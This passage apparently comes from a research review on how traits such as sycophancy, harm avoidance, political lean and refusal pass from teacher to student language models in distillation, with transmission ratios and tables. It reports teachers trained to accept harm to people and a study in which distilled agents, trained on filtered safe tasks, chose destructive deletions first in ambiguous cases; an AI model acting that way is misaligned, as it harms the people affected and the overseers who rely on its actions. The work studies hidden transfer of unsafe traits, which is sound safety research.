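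A different measure of sycophancy could also help separate the two explanations, because larger models aren't more sycophantic on every test. They were less sycophantic on the test in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). On a test like that, the two explanations would predict opposite results for most pairs of teachers.

The students provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Because each student's two teachers belong to the same family, all 16 log-ratios can be derived from six independent comparisons: three among the Qwen3 models, two among the Llama models and one between the OLMo-2 models. For instance, the value for Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-4B is the sum of those for 32B over 14B and 14B over 4B, and each reversed pair has the same value as the original pair with the opposite sign. The students are separate training runs, but an oddity in one teacher affects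 every student it helped to train. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 is therefore too low if it treats the students as independent.

Comparing individual questions might separate the explanations better than comparing averages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open model lineages and found that models with similar average rates can give in on quite different questions. In models trained with both SFT and DPO, most of the final pattern of which questions they gave in on was in place by the end of DPO. If students get their sycophancy from the preferred teacher, they might give in on the same questions as that teacher more often than any two models would. If they become sycophantic as a by-product of learning from a larger model, there is less reason to expect such a match.

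## Harm avoidance: teachers trained in opposite directions

The teachers in the sycophancy regression were existing models, and the more sycophantic of two was often also the larger, so comparing their students could not show which difference mattered. Training the teachers specifically for the experiment can avoid much of this problem. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained copies of one model either to accept or to avoid harm to people in workplace dilemmas. The copies then answered the same reasoning questions, which had nothing to do with harm, and Tang and Yen trained students with other base models only on the copies' correct answers. The harm-avoiding copy's students still usually came out more reluctant to harm people than the harm-accepting copy's.

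### What an experiment adds

Two copies of one model share their size, architecture and earlier training. If they are then trained in opposite directions on one trait, they differ mainly in that trait, so a difference between their students is hard to attribute to anything else.

Breeding experiments work the same way. In *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, Edwards, Rollmann and colleagues (2006) started from one population of fruit flies and bred some lines for high male aggression and others for low. Over 28 generations, they regressed the gap between the lines on the cumulative selection differential, the running total of how far the flies chosen for breeding differed from their generation's average. The slope, known as the realized heritability, was about 0.09. *Leveraging low-cost short-read sequencing* notes that one generation is enough for such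 an estimate. If the breeder picks two groups of parents at opposite extremes, the estimate is the difference between the offspring groups divided by the difference between the parent groups. The transmission ratio is the same calculation with one teacher and one student on each side.

The low figure for flies doesn't mean that models inherit more than flies do. A fly may fight often during a two-minute test because of circumstances that its offspring will not inherit. Training, by contrast, changes the teacher itself. When training makes the teachers very different and the test has over a thousand scenarios, little of the gap between them is noise, so the ratio almost entirely measures fidelity.

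Selecting for one trait can also change others. Edwards and colleagues therefore checked that their lines did not differ in resistance to starvation or in general movement, and Tang and Yen found no significant change in their teachers' capability or compliance with harmful requests. However, the two teachers came to write differently. The word "the" makes up 3.9% of the tokens in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 3.3% in the harm-accepting teacher's. Tang and Yen also had only one teacher for each direction, whereas the fly experiment had two lines for each, so a quirk of one teacher would affect all of its students.

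### The dilemmas and the lessons

The trait score comes from ManagerBench (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario puts the model in charge of an operation and offers two options, one of which meets the goal but harms people. In one scenario, the model runs a delivery fleet and can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm avoidance score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the harmless option.

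In a second set of scenarios, only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are at risk. "Control pragmatism" is the share of these scenarios in which the model goes ahead. Without this set, a model that avoids all damage would look very safe. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people in 96% of scenarios but went ahead in only 13% of those about objects.

The training data covered 6,943 questions, some from the science part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and some from a collection of open-ended reasoning problems. Tang and Yen kept a question only if all their versions of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once, so the students trained on the same questions and none learned from a teacher's mistakes. The students also improved by similar amounts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on held-out MMLU-Pro questions rose from 36.5% to 57.9% with the harm-accepting teacher and to 56.0%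 with the harm-avoiding one. Differences in what the students learned about science are therefore unlikely to explain any difference in how they treat people.

### Working out the ratio

The harm-accepting version of the main teacher, Qwen3-32B, avoids harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. The two Qwen2.5-7B students score 31.0% and 58.7%, which gives

transmission ratio = (58.7 − 31.0) / (56.3 − 24.9) = 27.7 / 31.4 = 0.88

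The same calculation for students based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B gives 23.5/31.4, or 0.75. The table also includes a third student, Ministral-8B, and the students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B. The unmodified teacher's composite scores imply that its own harm avoidance is about 51%.

| Student | Before distillation (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Unmodified teacher (%) | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Transmission ratio |
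|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 0.88 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 0.75 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 0.48 |

Subtracting the two students' scores cancels out any effect that distillation has equally on both. This is useful for Granite because learning from any version of Qwen3-32B made it more harm-avoiding. The harm-accepting teacher raised its score the least, to 28.1%, slightly above its score before distillation, while the unmodified teacher raised it to 44.7%. Comparing Granite only with its score before distillation would therefore miss the effect of the teacher's harm-accepting training.

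The ratio leaves out the mean shift for the same reason. Averaged over the two trained teachers, the Qwen2.5-7B students score 4 points above their teachers, the Granite students 1 point below, and the Ministral students 14 points below. Ministral started with the lowest score and stayed lowest with every teacher, so its students resemble their teachers less, both in average score and in how much of the difference between teachers they reproduce.

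The ratios of 0.88 and 0.75 are also on the high side, because each comes from the run with the largest gap out of three. Tang and Yen repeated the training of the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students with two more random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the parameters that training adds. The gap between the Qwen2.5-7B students was 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 points in the three runs, and the gap between the Granite students was 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7. Averaging over all three runs lowers the ratios to 0.74 and 0.62. The two teachers' students ranked in the same order in every run.

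The students may partly be inheriting general caution. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher goes ahead in 85% of the scenarios about objects, compared with 95% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite, the figures are 82% and 93%. These gaps are less than half as wide as the gaps in harm avoidance, so the students have mostly learned to weigh harm to people differently, though they have also learned some reluctance to damage objects.

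### Same test, same prompt

Such a ratio makes sense only if teachers and students are tested in the same way. Tang and Yen asked both to reason step by step before choosing. Using the same prompt matters because its effect differs between models. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-7B avoids harm in 35% of scenarios when it reasons first and 17% when it answers directly, whereas Granite avoids harm in 24% with reasoning and 33% without.

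Copying a teacher's score from another publication would be risky for the same reason. Simhi and colleagues report 20.5% harm avoidance for Qwen3-32B with their own prompt, far below the 51% it reached in the distillation study. The unmodified teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student scored 45.6%, which is lower than its teacher's score in that study but would make it seem far more cautious than its teacher if compared with the 20.5% figure.

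### When the student writes the text

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation. If S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to an answer y to a question q, training lowers the average of

ln S(y | q) − ln T(y | q)

over the student's own answers. An answer that the teacher finds less likely than the student does becomes rarer. (Granite and Qwen3-32B divide text into tokens differently, so for Granite they compared probabilities over the shortest stretches of text at which both divisions line up.)

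With step-by-step prompting, the Qwen2.5-7B students of the harm-avoiding teacher averaged 35.8% over three seeds, and those of the other teacher 28.4%. The Granite students averaged 42.5% and 33.4%. The teachers are the same as before, 31.4 points apart, so the ratios of the student gap to the teacher gap are 0.24 for Qwen and 0.29 for Granite. The harm-avoiding teacher's student scored higher in all six comparisons. The same was true with direct answers, although one of those six differences was not significant.

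The fair comparison is with the three-run averages for sequence distillation, 0.74 and 0.62. On-policy distillation passed on roughly a third as much of the difference to Qwen2.5-7B and a little under half as much to Granite. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives one likely reason. The teacher corrects only what the student already tends to write, so the student has little chance to learn habits that appear only in the teacher's answers.

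The two experiments also differ in the amount of training. Both went through the questions about twice, but sequence distillation used ten times the peak learning rate and made about four times as many updates, because its batches held 16 answers instead of 64. Tang and Yen tried only one setting for the on-policy runs. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap, so the lower ratios don't yet show that on-policy distillation is inherently less faithful.

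Harm avoidance also passed from teacher to student without any gain in skill. Granite's accuracy on the held-out science questions fell below its starting level in all nine on-policy runs, but its harm avoidance still depended on the teacher.

### More than two teachers

Two teachers aren't enough to show whether student scores change linearly with teacher scores, but the unmodified teacher provides a third point. The harm-accepting and unmodified teachers are 26 points apart, and the ratio between them is 0.57 for the Qwen2.5-7B students and 0.65 for the Granite students. The unmodified and harm-avoiding teachers are only about 6 points apart, and the ratios are 2.3 and 1.2. These higher ratios could mean that students exaggerate differences at the cautious end of the scale, but they could also be noise, since changing the seed alone moved a student's score by 4 to 9 points in five of twelve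 comparisons.

In a more informative experiment, Tang and Yen trained students on mixtures of answers from the harm-accepting and the unmodified teacher. As the unmodified teacher's share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the Qwen2.5-7B student's harm avoidance went from 31.0% to 39.3%, 47.4%, 49.2% and 45.6%, and Granite's went from 28.1% to 35.3%, 38.2%, 46.5% and 44.7%. The rise up to 75% looks fairly steady, and the small drop at 100% is within the usual variation between seeds. There is no sign of a threshold below which the harm-accepting answers have no effect.

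### The control teacher

Tang and Yen also trained a control teacher in the same format on harmless matters such as the order of lists and units of measurement. They needed one because, in a pilot study, a similar control had also become more likely to accept harm. Its shift was 68% as large as that of the trait-trained teacher with direct answers, and 59% as large with step-by-step answers. Most of the apparent effect of the trait training therefore came from the format, which they changed before the main study.

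The main study used the control teacher to check the other teachers and filter the questions, but trained no student on it. This has little effect on the ratio, because both trained teachers went through the same kind of training and any shared side effect cancels. However, it makes each half of the gap harder to interpret. When the harm-accepting teacher's student differs from the unmodified teacher's student, some of the difference could come from the teacher's extra training, regardless of its direction.

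In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained students from two teachers. One had learned to delete files and accounts, and the other, a matched control, had learned the same tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. Comparing their students separated the effect of the deletion trait from a general effect of distillation. Only the effect of the trait remained once the agents could investigate before acting.

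In the main result, students trained on ostensibly safe tasks, with every mention of deletion filtered out, chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the same model without distillation. Individual seeds ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the result also shows the risk of relying on one student. These numbers don't give a transmission ratio, because the teacher's target of at least 80% applies to tasks that call for deletion, not to the ambiguous ones.

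### Weaker results with Mistral

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of a teacher from another developer, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap between the two versions' students was much smaller than with the Qwen3-32B teachers, falling from 27.7 to 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, from 15.2 to 6.0 for Ministral and from 23.5 to 0.3 for Granite.

The students did not always score in the expected order either. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting Mistral teacher scored 30.8%, higher than the 26.6% of the unmodified teacher's student. The Granite students of all three Mistral teachers scored between 30% and 31%. These pairs have one seed each, so the 4-point reversal may well be luck, but luck is a poor explanation for Granite's gap falling from 23.5 points to almost nothing.

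Evidently, Granite can come to resemble a teacher, and the Mistral teachers can pass on some of their behaviour, since Qwen2.5-7B picked it up. The strength of inheritance seems to depend on the particular pairing of student and teacher. Having the same developer doesn't predict it in any simple way, because Ministral followed the Mistral teacher less than Qwen2.5-7B did, even though Ministral and that teacher share a developer.

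The result may also depend on the amount of data. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) compared students of a teacher with a trait to matched students of a teacher without it. Preferences for animals and plants passed more weakly and erratically to a student from a different model family than the teacher, but the effect still grew with the number of training examples. A ratio near zero after about 7,000 questions therefore might not stay near zero after 100,000.

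### Divergence tokens

A correct solution to a physics problem seems unlikely to express a view on injuring pedestrians, so Tang and Yen used divergence tokens to look for the parts of an answer that might carry the trait. At each position in an answer, they compared the two trained teachers' most likely tokens. A token counts as divergent if it is the most likely one for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher.

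The idea comes from work on preferences that pass from teacher to student through sequences of numbers. Schrodi and colleagues found that students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, and that leaving those tokens out weakened it, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026).

In the reasoning answers, only about 2% of tokens diverge, or roughly 11 in an answer of about 550. Schrodi and colleagues found a much higher share in number sequences, perhaps because almost any digit can come next in a list, whereas a worked solution leaves little choice of wording. Tang and Yen removed the diverging tokens from the training loss, so the student still read them but did not learn to produce them. This narrowed the gap between the students but did not close it, and accuracy did not change significantly. The diverging tokens therefore transmitted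 far more of the trait than their number would suggest, but the other 98% transmitted some of it too. This is plausible because two teachers can agree on the most likely token and still give it different probabilities.

The divergent tokens look harmless. Half of those in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers are function words such as "the", "a" and "is". In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, 53% are content words. Some words diverge for only one teacher, such as "spread" and "round" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. Tang and Yen point out that these words have no obvious link to safety. However, all four occur in the short sentences they used to train the teachers, for example in phrases about harm "spread" thinly or rounding a risk down. Some divergence may therefore be vocabulary left over from that training. It is not known whether this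 vocabulary can shift a student's choices or only accompanies whatever does.

### Rewriting the answers

If word choice carries the trait, a paraphrase by another model might remove it. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the Qwen3-32B teachers' answers, leaving the final line of each unchanged, and then trained new students on the rewritten text. In every combination of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still significantly more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

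For Granite students, the gap was 23.5 points with the original answers, 22.2 after Qwen2.5-7B had rewritten them, 14.7 after Ministral had, and 7.3 after Granite itself had. The gap for Ministral students was also smaller after Ministral's rewriting (3.7 points) than after Granite's (14.2 points). A paraphrase in the student's own style may remove more of what is distinctive about the teacher, but two students are weak evidence for a general rule.

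Paraphrasing kept many of the divergence tokens. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63 to 66% of the words at divergent positions in the originals were divergent again, compared with 6 to 12% of words from randomly chosen positions. But some of these words diverge easily wherever they occur. When Tang and Yen picked other occurrences of the same words where possible, 38 to 55% were divergent after rewriting.

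The rewriting models also affected the students' harm avoidance. When Ministral rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B students lost 10 to 27 points, whichever teacher they had. When Granite rewrote them, the unmodified teacher's student gained 19 points and overtook the harm-avoiding teacher's student, which gained 11. A student trained on rewritten answers in effect learns from both the teacher and the rewriter, and the ratio between the original teachers captures only the teacher's influence.

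### Preference training afterwards

Developers usually train a model further after distillation, which might wash out an inherited trait. Tang and Yen took Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the harm-accepting and the unmodified teacher and applied DPO with 5,000 pairs of answers, preferring the safer answer in each. Harm avoidance rose in all four students:

| Student | Teacher | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
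|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7 | 72.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised both students' scores by similar amounts, so the gap between them only narrowed from 14.6 points to 12.8. In terms of the Price equation, the mean shift changed but the slope changed little. For Granite, DPO removed more than half of the inherited difference, reducing the gap from 16.6 points to 7.0. A second version of DPO, with pairs written in the style of ManagerBench, trained the students directly on the choice between protecting people and achieving goals, but still left gaps of 15.0 points for Qwen and 7.6 for Granite.

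Supervised training on safe answers closed the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, but it did so by lowering harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% in all four students, which left little room for a difference. Compliance with harmful requests also rose sharply. A small gap therefore does not show that the students are safe, since all of them may score low.

### Why the refusal tests showed no order

Tang and Yen tested the students on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model fulfils harmful requests. The students did not consistently resemble their teachers on these tests. On HarmBench, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B complied with 20.5% of requests and the student of the harm-avoiding one with 22.0%, the reverse of the expected order. The Granite students differed slightly in the expected direction, at 7.0% for the harm-accepting teacher's student and 5.5% for the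 harm-avoiding teacher's. The Ministral students differed more, at 39.0% and 29.5% respectively.

The teachers hardly differed in refusal, because their training concerned workplace decisions and left their compliance with harmful requests almost unchanged. The denominator of the ratio is therefore close to zero, which magnifies any noise in the numerator, so the result doesn't show that refusal is not heritable.

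In the seed replications, the harm avoidance of the Qwen2.5-7B students has a standard deviation between seeds of 4.5 points for one teacher and 1.7 for the other, so the difference between one student of each teacher has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The teachers are 31.4 points apart, which gives the ratio of the student difference to the teacher difference a standard error of 0.15. If the teachers were 3 points apart, the standard error would be 1.6, and the experiment could not distinguish perfect copying from none.

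In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusal by adjustable amounts and calculated the same ratio, the student's change divided by the teacher's, for each setting. With the mildest setting, their Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 5 of 100 harmful requests instead of 4, and its student with 7 instead of 6. The ratio is exactly 1, but they call it unreliable because it is based on one extra answer from each model. With the strongest setting, the teacher went from 4 to 92 and the student from 6 to 60, so the ratio of 0.61 is based on a real difference between teachers.

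## Stated values: students trained only on ordinary tasks

Tang and Yen's students read several hundred words of reasoning per question, and their two opposed teachers had the same kind of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) changed both conditions. They used five training routes to make teachers side with one demographic group or another on survey questions, then had the teachers answer ordinary exercises, often with a single letter or digit. Students trained on those answers took on only a little of the teachers' lean, and the amount depended on the teacher's training route, even when the teachers had nearly equal scores.

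### Teachers that lean towards one group

The survey questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked US adults. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They built the teachers' training data from half of each set, reworded in 25 ways, and used the other half only for testing.

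For each comparison they built eleven training corpora, raising the share of examples that give the first group's answer from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained all the teachers from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, starting with SFT to teach them to reply with an option number. Some teachers had no further training, while others were then trained with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers earning more reward than the model's average for the same question. When training had several stages, only the last used a skewed corpus.

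The trait score is the agreement score,

agreement score = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model picks the first group's most common answer and n₂ the number on which it picks the second group's. At 0.5 the model sides with each group equally often. Answers that match neither group drop out. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, so on a two-option question a model that is 51% sure counts the same as one that is 99% sure.

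For each comparison and route, Liu and colleagues picked one teacher that leaned towards the first group and one that leaned towards the second. On party, for example, the two teachers trained by SFT alone scored 0.72 and 0.26. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sources: WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two nouns), MMLU, and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). None of the questions is about opinions. The WinoGrande answers are single digits and the MMLU answers single letters, while the GSM8K answers include the working. Tang and Yen had discarded wrong answers, but here the students trained on them too. Many answers were wrong, since the teachers averaged 54% on held-out WinoGrande questions, where guessing gives 50%.

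### A wide gap between teachers, a narrow one between students

The preference gap is the difference in agreement score between two students that differ only in which of the two opposed teachers labelled their data. It is the numerator of the transmission ratio. A positive gap means the students lean the same way as their teachers.

The average gap was positive for each of the five routes, three question sources, three comparisons and three student models. These 14 averages regroup the same 135 pairs of students, so they are not independent, and the gap may have been negative for some pairs. The table gives the average gap for each student model in points, where one point is 0.01 on the agreement score. The teachers trained on rewordings of the "covered" questions but not of the "new" ones.

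| Model | Gap, covered questions | Transmission ratio | Gap, new questions | Transmission ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | – | 29.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 0.06 | 3.8 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 0.09 | 3.8 | 0.13 |

These ratios are far below the 0.48 to 0.88 for harm avoidance. The tests have 52 to 100 questions, so switching one answer from one group to the other moves the score by at least 1 to 2 points. The Qwen gap is therefore equivalent to about one answer.

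One likely reason is that the students' training labels carried little information. A WinoGrande label carries at most one bit and an MMLU label two, far less than a worked solution. The test may also have been unable to show much of a gap. Before any survey training, Llama-3.1-8B and two other base models of similar size picked the first option on about 95% or more of the questions. The students never trained on survey questions either, and if they also mostly picked the first option, their answers would have differed little even when their teachers held opposed values. Liu and colleagues didn't score the base models' answers because of this bias toward the first option, and they report gaps rather than scores for the students, so there is no estimate of the mean shift.

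The students' gaps are about as wide on new questions as on covered ones, although the teachers' gap is more than twice as wide on covered ones. The difference in the teachers' gap alone doubles the ratio for Llama-3.2-3B. If the students had picked up their teachers' answers to particular questions, their gaps should have been wider on the covered questions too. They seem to have picked up something more general, either a broad lean or a habit of answering.

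Llama-3.2-3B comes from the same family as the teachers but did not inherit the most. OLMo-2-1B had a wider gap on covered questions and an equal gap on new ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base inherited the least, even though distillation changed it enough to lower its GSM8K accuracy from 68.9% to 29.6%. Three students that also differ in size and earlier training are too few to show how much being in the same family affects inheritance. Models in the same family are also less closely related than models that share a base model, and none of these students shared one with the teachers.

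### Amplification in the teacher

Most of the study examines an earlier step, in which the teachers acquire their lean from the corpus. Liu and colleagues use the term "amplification" for cases where a model's agreement score is further from 0.5 than the corpus's. For example, a teacher trained with SFT and then DPO on 60% Democratic answers scores 0.75.

Across the 15 pairs of opposed teachers, the two corpora differ by 38 points on average, the teachers by 62.8 and the students by 1.5 to 5.6. Training the teachers widened the difference by about two thirds, and distillation then cut it to less than a tenth of the teachers' difference. Comparing the students directly with the corpora would combine amplification in the teachers and transmission to the students into one number.

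Part of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every two-option question would pick it every time and score 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification shrank for all five routes, most of all for SFT alone, but did not disappear. It also occurred mainly on covered questions and when the models answered directly. When they reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the corpus.

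A training route can amplify strongly without transmitting strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by DPO amplified more than any other route in all three comparisons, yet students of teachers trained this way had the smallest gaps.

### Equal scores, unequal transmission

Liu and colleagues matched their teachers so that, within each comparison, the five that leaned the same way scored within 0.1 of one another on covered questions. If a teacher's score determined what its students received, the five training routes should have produced nearly equal gaps. But the gap varied more between routes than between comparisons, question sources or student models. It was largest when the teachers were trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest with SFT and then DPO.

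The small remaining mismatches do not explain this. In the published scores, opposed teachers were on average 62.7 points apart for the GRPO route and 65.0 for the DPO route, yet the DPO students were closer together. Among the individual comparisons, opposed teachers differed most on education, by 74.6 points, but the students differed most on religion, where the teachers were 64.6 points apart.

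The ranking of the routes is less certain. Each route has only three pairs of teachers, one per comparison, so a quirk in one teacher affects nine pairs of students. When Liu and colleagues repeated the party training with other random seeds, a Llama-3.1-8B teacher's score typically varied by 2 to 6 points, depending on the route. They did not repeat the students' training in this way. The teachers were also matched only on covered questions, so they may still differ on others.

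Teachers with equal scores can differ in how sure they are of their answers. Confidence runs from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability. After training on a balanced corpus, average confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone, about 0.5 for SFT then GRPO, about 0.7 for SFT then DPO, and higher for the two routes that combined all three methods. The routes that transmitted the most and the least are adjacent in the middle of that order, so confidence alone is a poor explanation of how much a route transmits.

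The scores also don't measure how stable a model's political lean is. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues halved the change that the last training stage had made to each model's parameters. Two-stage models that had first leaned Republican and then Democratic switched 59% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 1% for models that had leaned Democratic throughout.

Biologists also expect parents with equal traits to have offspring with different traits, because the same total G + E can contain different amounts of the inherited part, G. But E varies haphazardly between individuals, whereas the difference between these teachers is associated with a known training history. A regression that omits this history can make systematic errors.

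As an invented example, suppose that a student's score is 45 + 0.1z points if its teacher came by one route and 49 + 0.02z if it came by another, where z is the teacher's score. Teachers scoring 60 and 80 then have students scoring 51 and 53 on the first route, and 50.2 and 50.6 on the second. If both routes are equally represented at both teacher scores, the sample's slope is 0.06, halfway between the two true slopes. If the teachers at 80 all came by the first route and those at 60 by the second, the slope is (53 − 50.2)/20 = 0.14, steeper than either. If the routes are swapped, the slope is (50.6 − 51)/20 = −0.02, and students' scores seem to fall as their teachers' scores rise.

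Regressing students on existing teachers carries this risk, because developers train their models differently and those differences may be why the models' leanings differ. The remedy is to estimate a separate slope for each route, which requires knowing how each teacher was trained. If the regression omits the route, its effect becomes part of the errors e in the Price equation, and e may then covary with the weights if teachers from some routes have more students.

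### Opinions or option numbers

The students may not have inherited opinions at all. The teachers learned to answer survey questions with option numbers, and this affected how they answered WinoGrande, which also numbers its options. The correct answer is "1" for 51% of WinoGrande questions, but the teachers answered "1" between 13% and 95% of the time. Opposed teachers from the same route differed by up to 65 percentage points. The largest difference was on religion after SFT and GRPO, which were also the comparison and route with the widest student gaps.

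On religion, the teacher that sided with evangelicals chose "1" less often than the opposing teacher on all five routes. The evangelicals' most common answer also had the higher option number on 67% of the covered questions. A student that had learned only to avoid "1" would therefore appear to side with evangelicals.

Liu and colleagues reply that the gap was also positive for students trained on MMLU, where the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and on GSM8K, which has no answer options. This is good evidence that number habits are not the whole explanation, but they could still explain some of the difference between routes, and so some of the unequal transmission.

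The teachers' scores also depend on the numbers. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the relation between corpus and score usually reversed too, so that models trained on more Democratic answers scored as more Republican. Much of the teachers' agreement score evidently reflected a preference for certain numbers.

### What a survey answer can show

A survey answer shows which option a model picks when asked in a particular form, and the transmission of this behaviour can be measured like that of any other. The answer is weaker evidence of the views of the group whose answer it matches. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans gave similar spreads of answers and differed only in which answer was most common, so a model can pick "the Democratic answer" when nearly as many Republicans gave it.

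An average over questions can also hide how a model's answers to different questions are related. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four models with respondents to the World Values Survey. In one setup, a Mistral model came as close to the average answers of Americans as Western countries come to each other. But the correlations between its answers to different questions differed more from the Americans' than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other. Similarly, a student could match its teacher's agreement score while siding with the group on different questions.

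Stated values also do not reliably predict choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then asked them to choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from Reddit posts. The models' stated values and the values behind their choices had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for human participants. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, used three methods to elicit values and found that all three gave results only weakly correlated with the models' preferred actions.

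Asking models directly what they would do predicts their behaviour even less well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations from a description of the situation. The average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, or 0.16 when the models were asked about AI assistants in general. A student might therefore inherit its teacher's stated values without inheriting the teacher's behaviour.

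When Huang and colleagues measured models' choices instead of their statements, the ten models they tested had almost identical value profiles in the Reddit situations, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. A regression on teachers this similar would have almost no variation to work with, so an experimenter would have to train the teachers to differ, as Liu and colleagues did for stated opinions. Their training did not consistently affect related behaviour. As the mix of opinions in the corpus changed, the models' scores on two tests of social bias stayed roughly level. Scores on a test of decisions about individuals did vary, but the direction depended on the comparison and on which group's opinions dominated.

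## Refusal: when students do not take after the teacher

Stated values passed only weakly from teacher to student but still left a small gap between students of opposed teachers, whereas refusal sometimes doesn't pass at all. A student whose teacher refuses almost every time may refuse no more often than it did before training. Another student of the same teacher, trained on the same prompts by a different method, can pick up most of the teacher's tendency to refuse. We can't work out why from the best-known family of distilled models, because all its students have the same teacher.

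### One teacher and six students

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, along with six smaller models distilled from it, four based on Qwen models and two on Llama models. Newer models have long since overtaken all seven, but they remain a useful historical case because outsiders gave the teacher and the students the same tests. DeepSeek used sequence distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the students as having had supervised training on about 800,000 samples and no reinforcement learning.

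Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested the students on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark with two tasks. The first, risk identification, consists of multiple-choice questions about risky content and is scored on accuracy. The second consists of risky questions that a model should decline, and is scored on refusal rate, responsibility rate (how often the model gives responsible guidance) and harm rate (how often the answer is harmful).

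Zhang and colleagues compared each student with an undistilled model of the same type and size. On average, the students refused slightly less often than the undistilled models (59.36% against 60.65%), but they also gave fewer harmful answers (3.13% against 5.58%). The students had lower rates of risk identification (74.00% against 76.17%) and responsibility (50.65% against 55.58%).

The same group had already tested the teacher in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). It scored 71.41% on risk identification, refused 67.60% of risky questions and gave no harmful answers. The table gives each undistilled model's scores, followed by those of the matching student.

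| Student | Risk identification (%) | Refusal rate (%) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50 → 54.44 | 58.96 → 58.96 | 15.77 → 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01 → 66.50 | 64.15 → 60.48 | 7.13 → 3.02 |
| Llama 8B | 69.18 → 76.45 | 60.69 → 59.40 | 3.67 → 3.02 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.64 → 81.88 | 63.93 → 59.40 | 0.00 → 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.68 → 82.13 | 63.71 → 62.85 | 0.00 → 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 87.43 → 82.58 | 52.48 → 55.08 | 6.91 → 3.46 |

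On refusal, all six students are closer to their undistilled counterparts than to their teacher. The teacher refuses more often than any of the undistilled models, so a student that took after it should refuse more often than its counterpart. Only the Llama 70B student does, while four students refuse less often and one refuses exactly as often.

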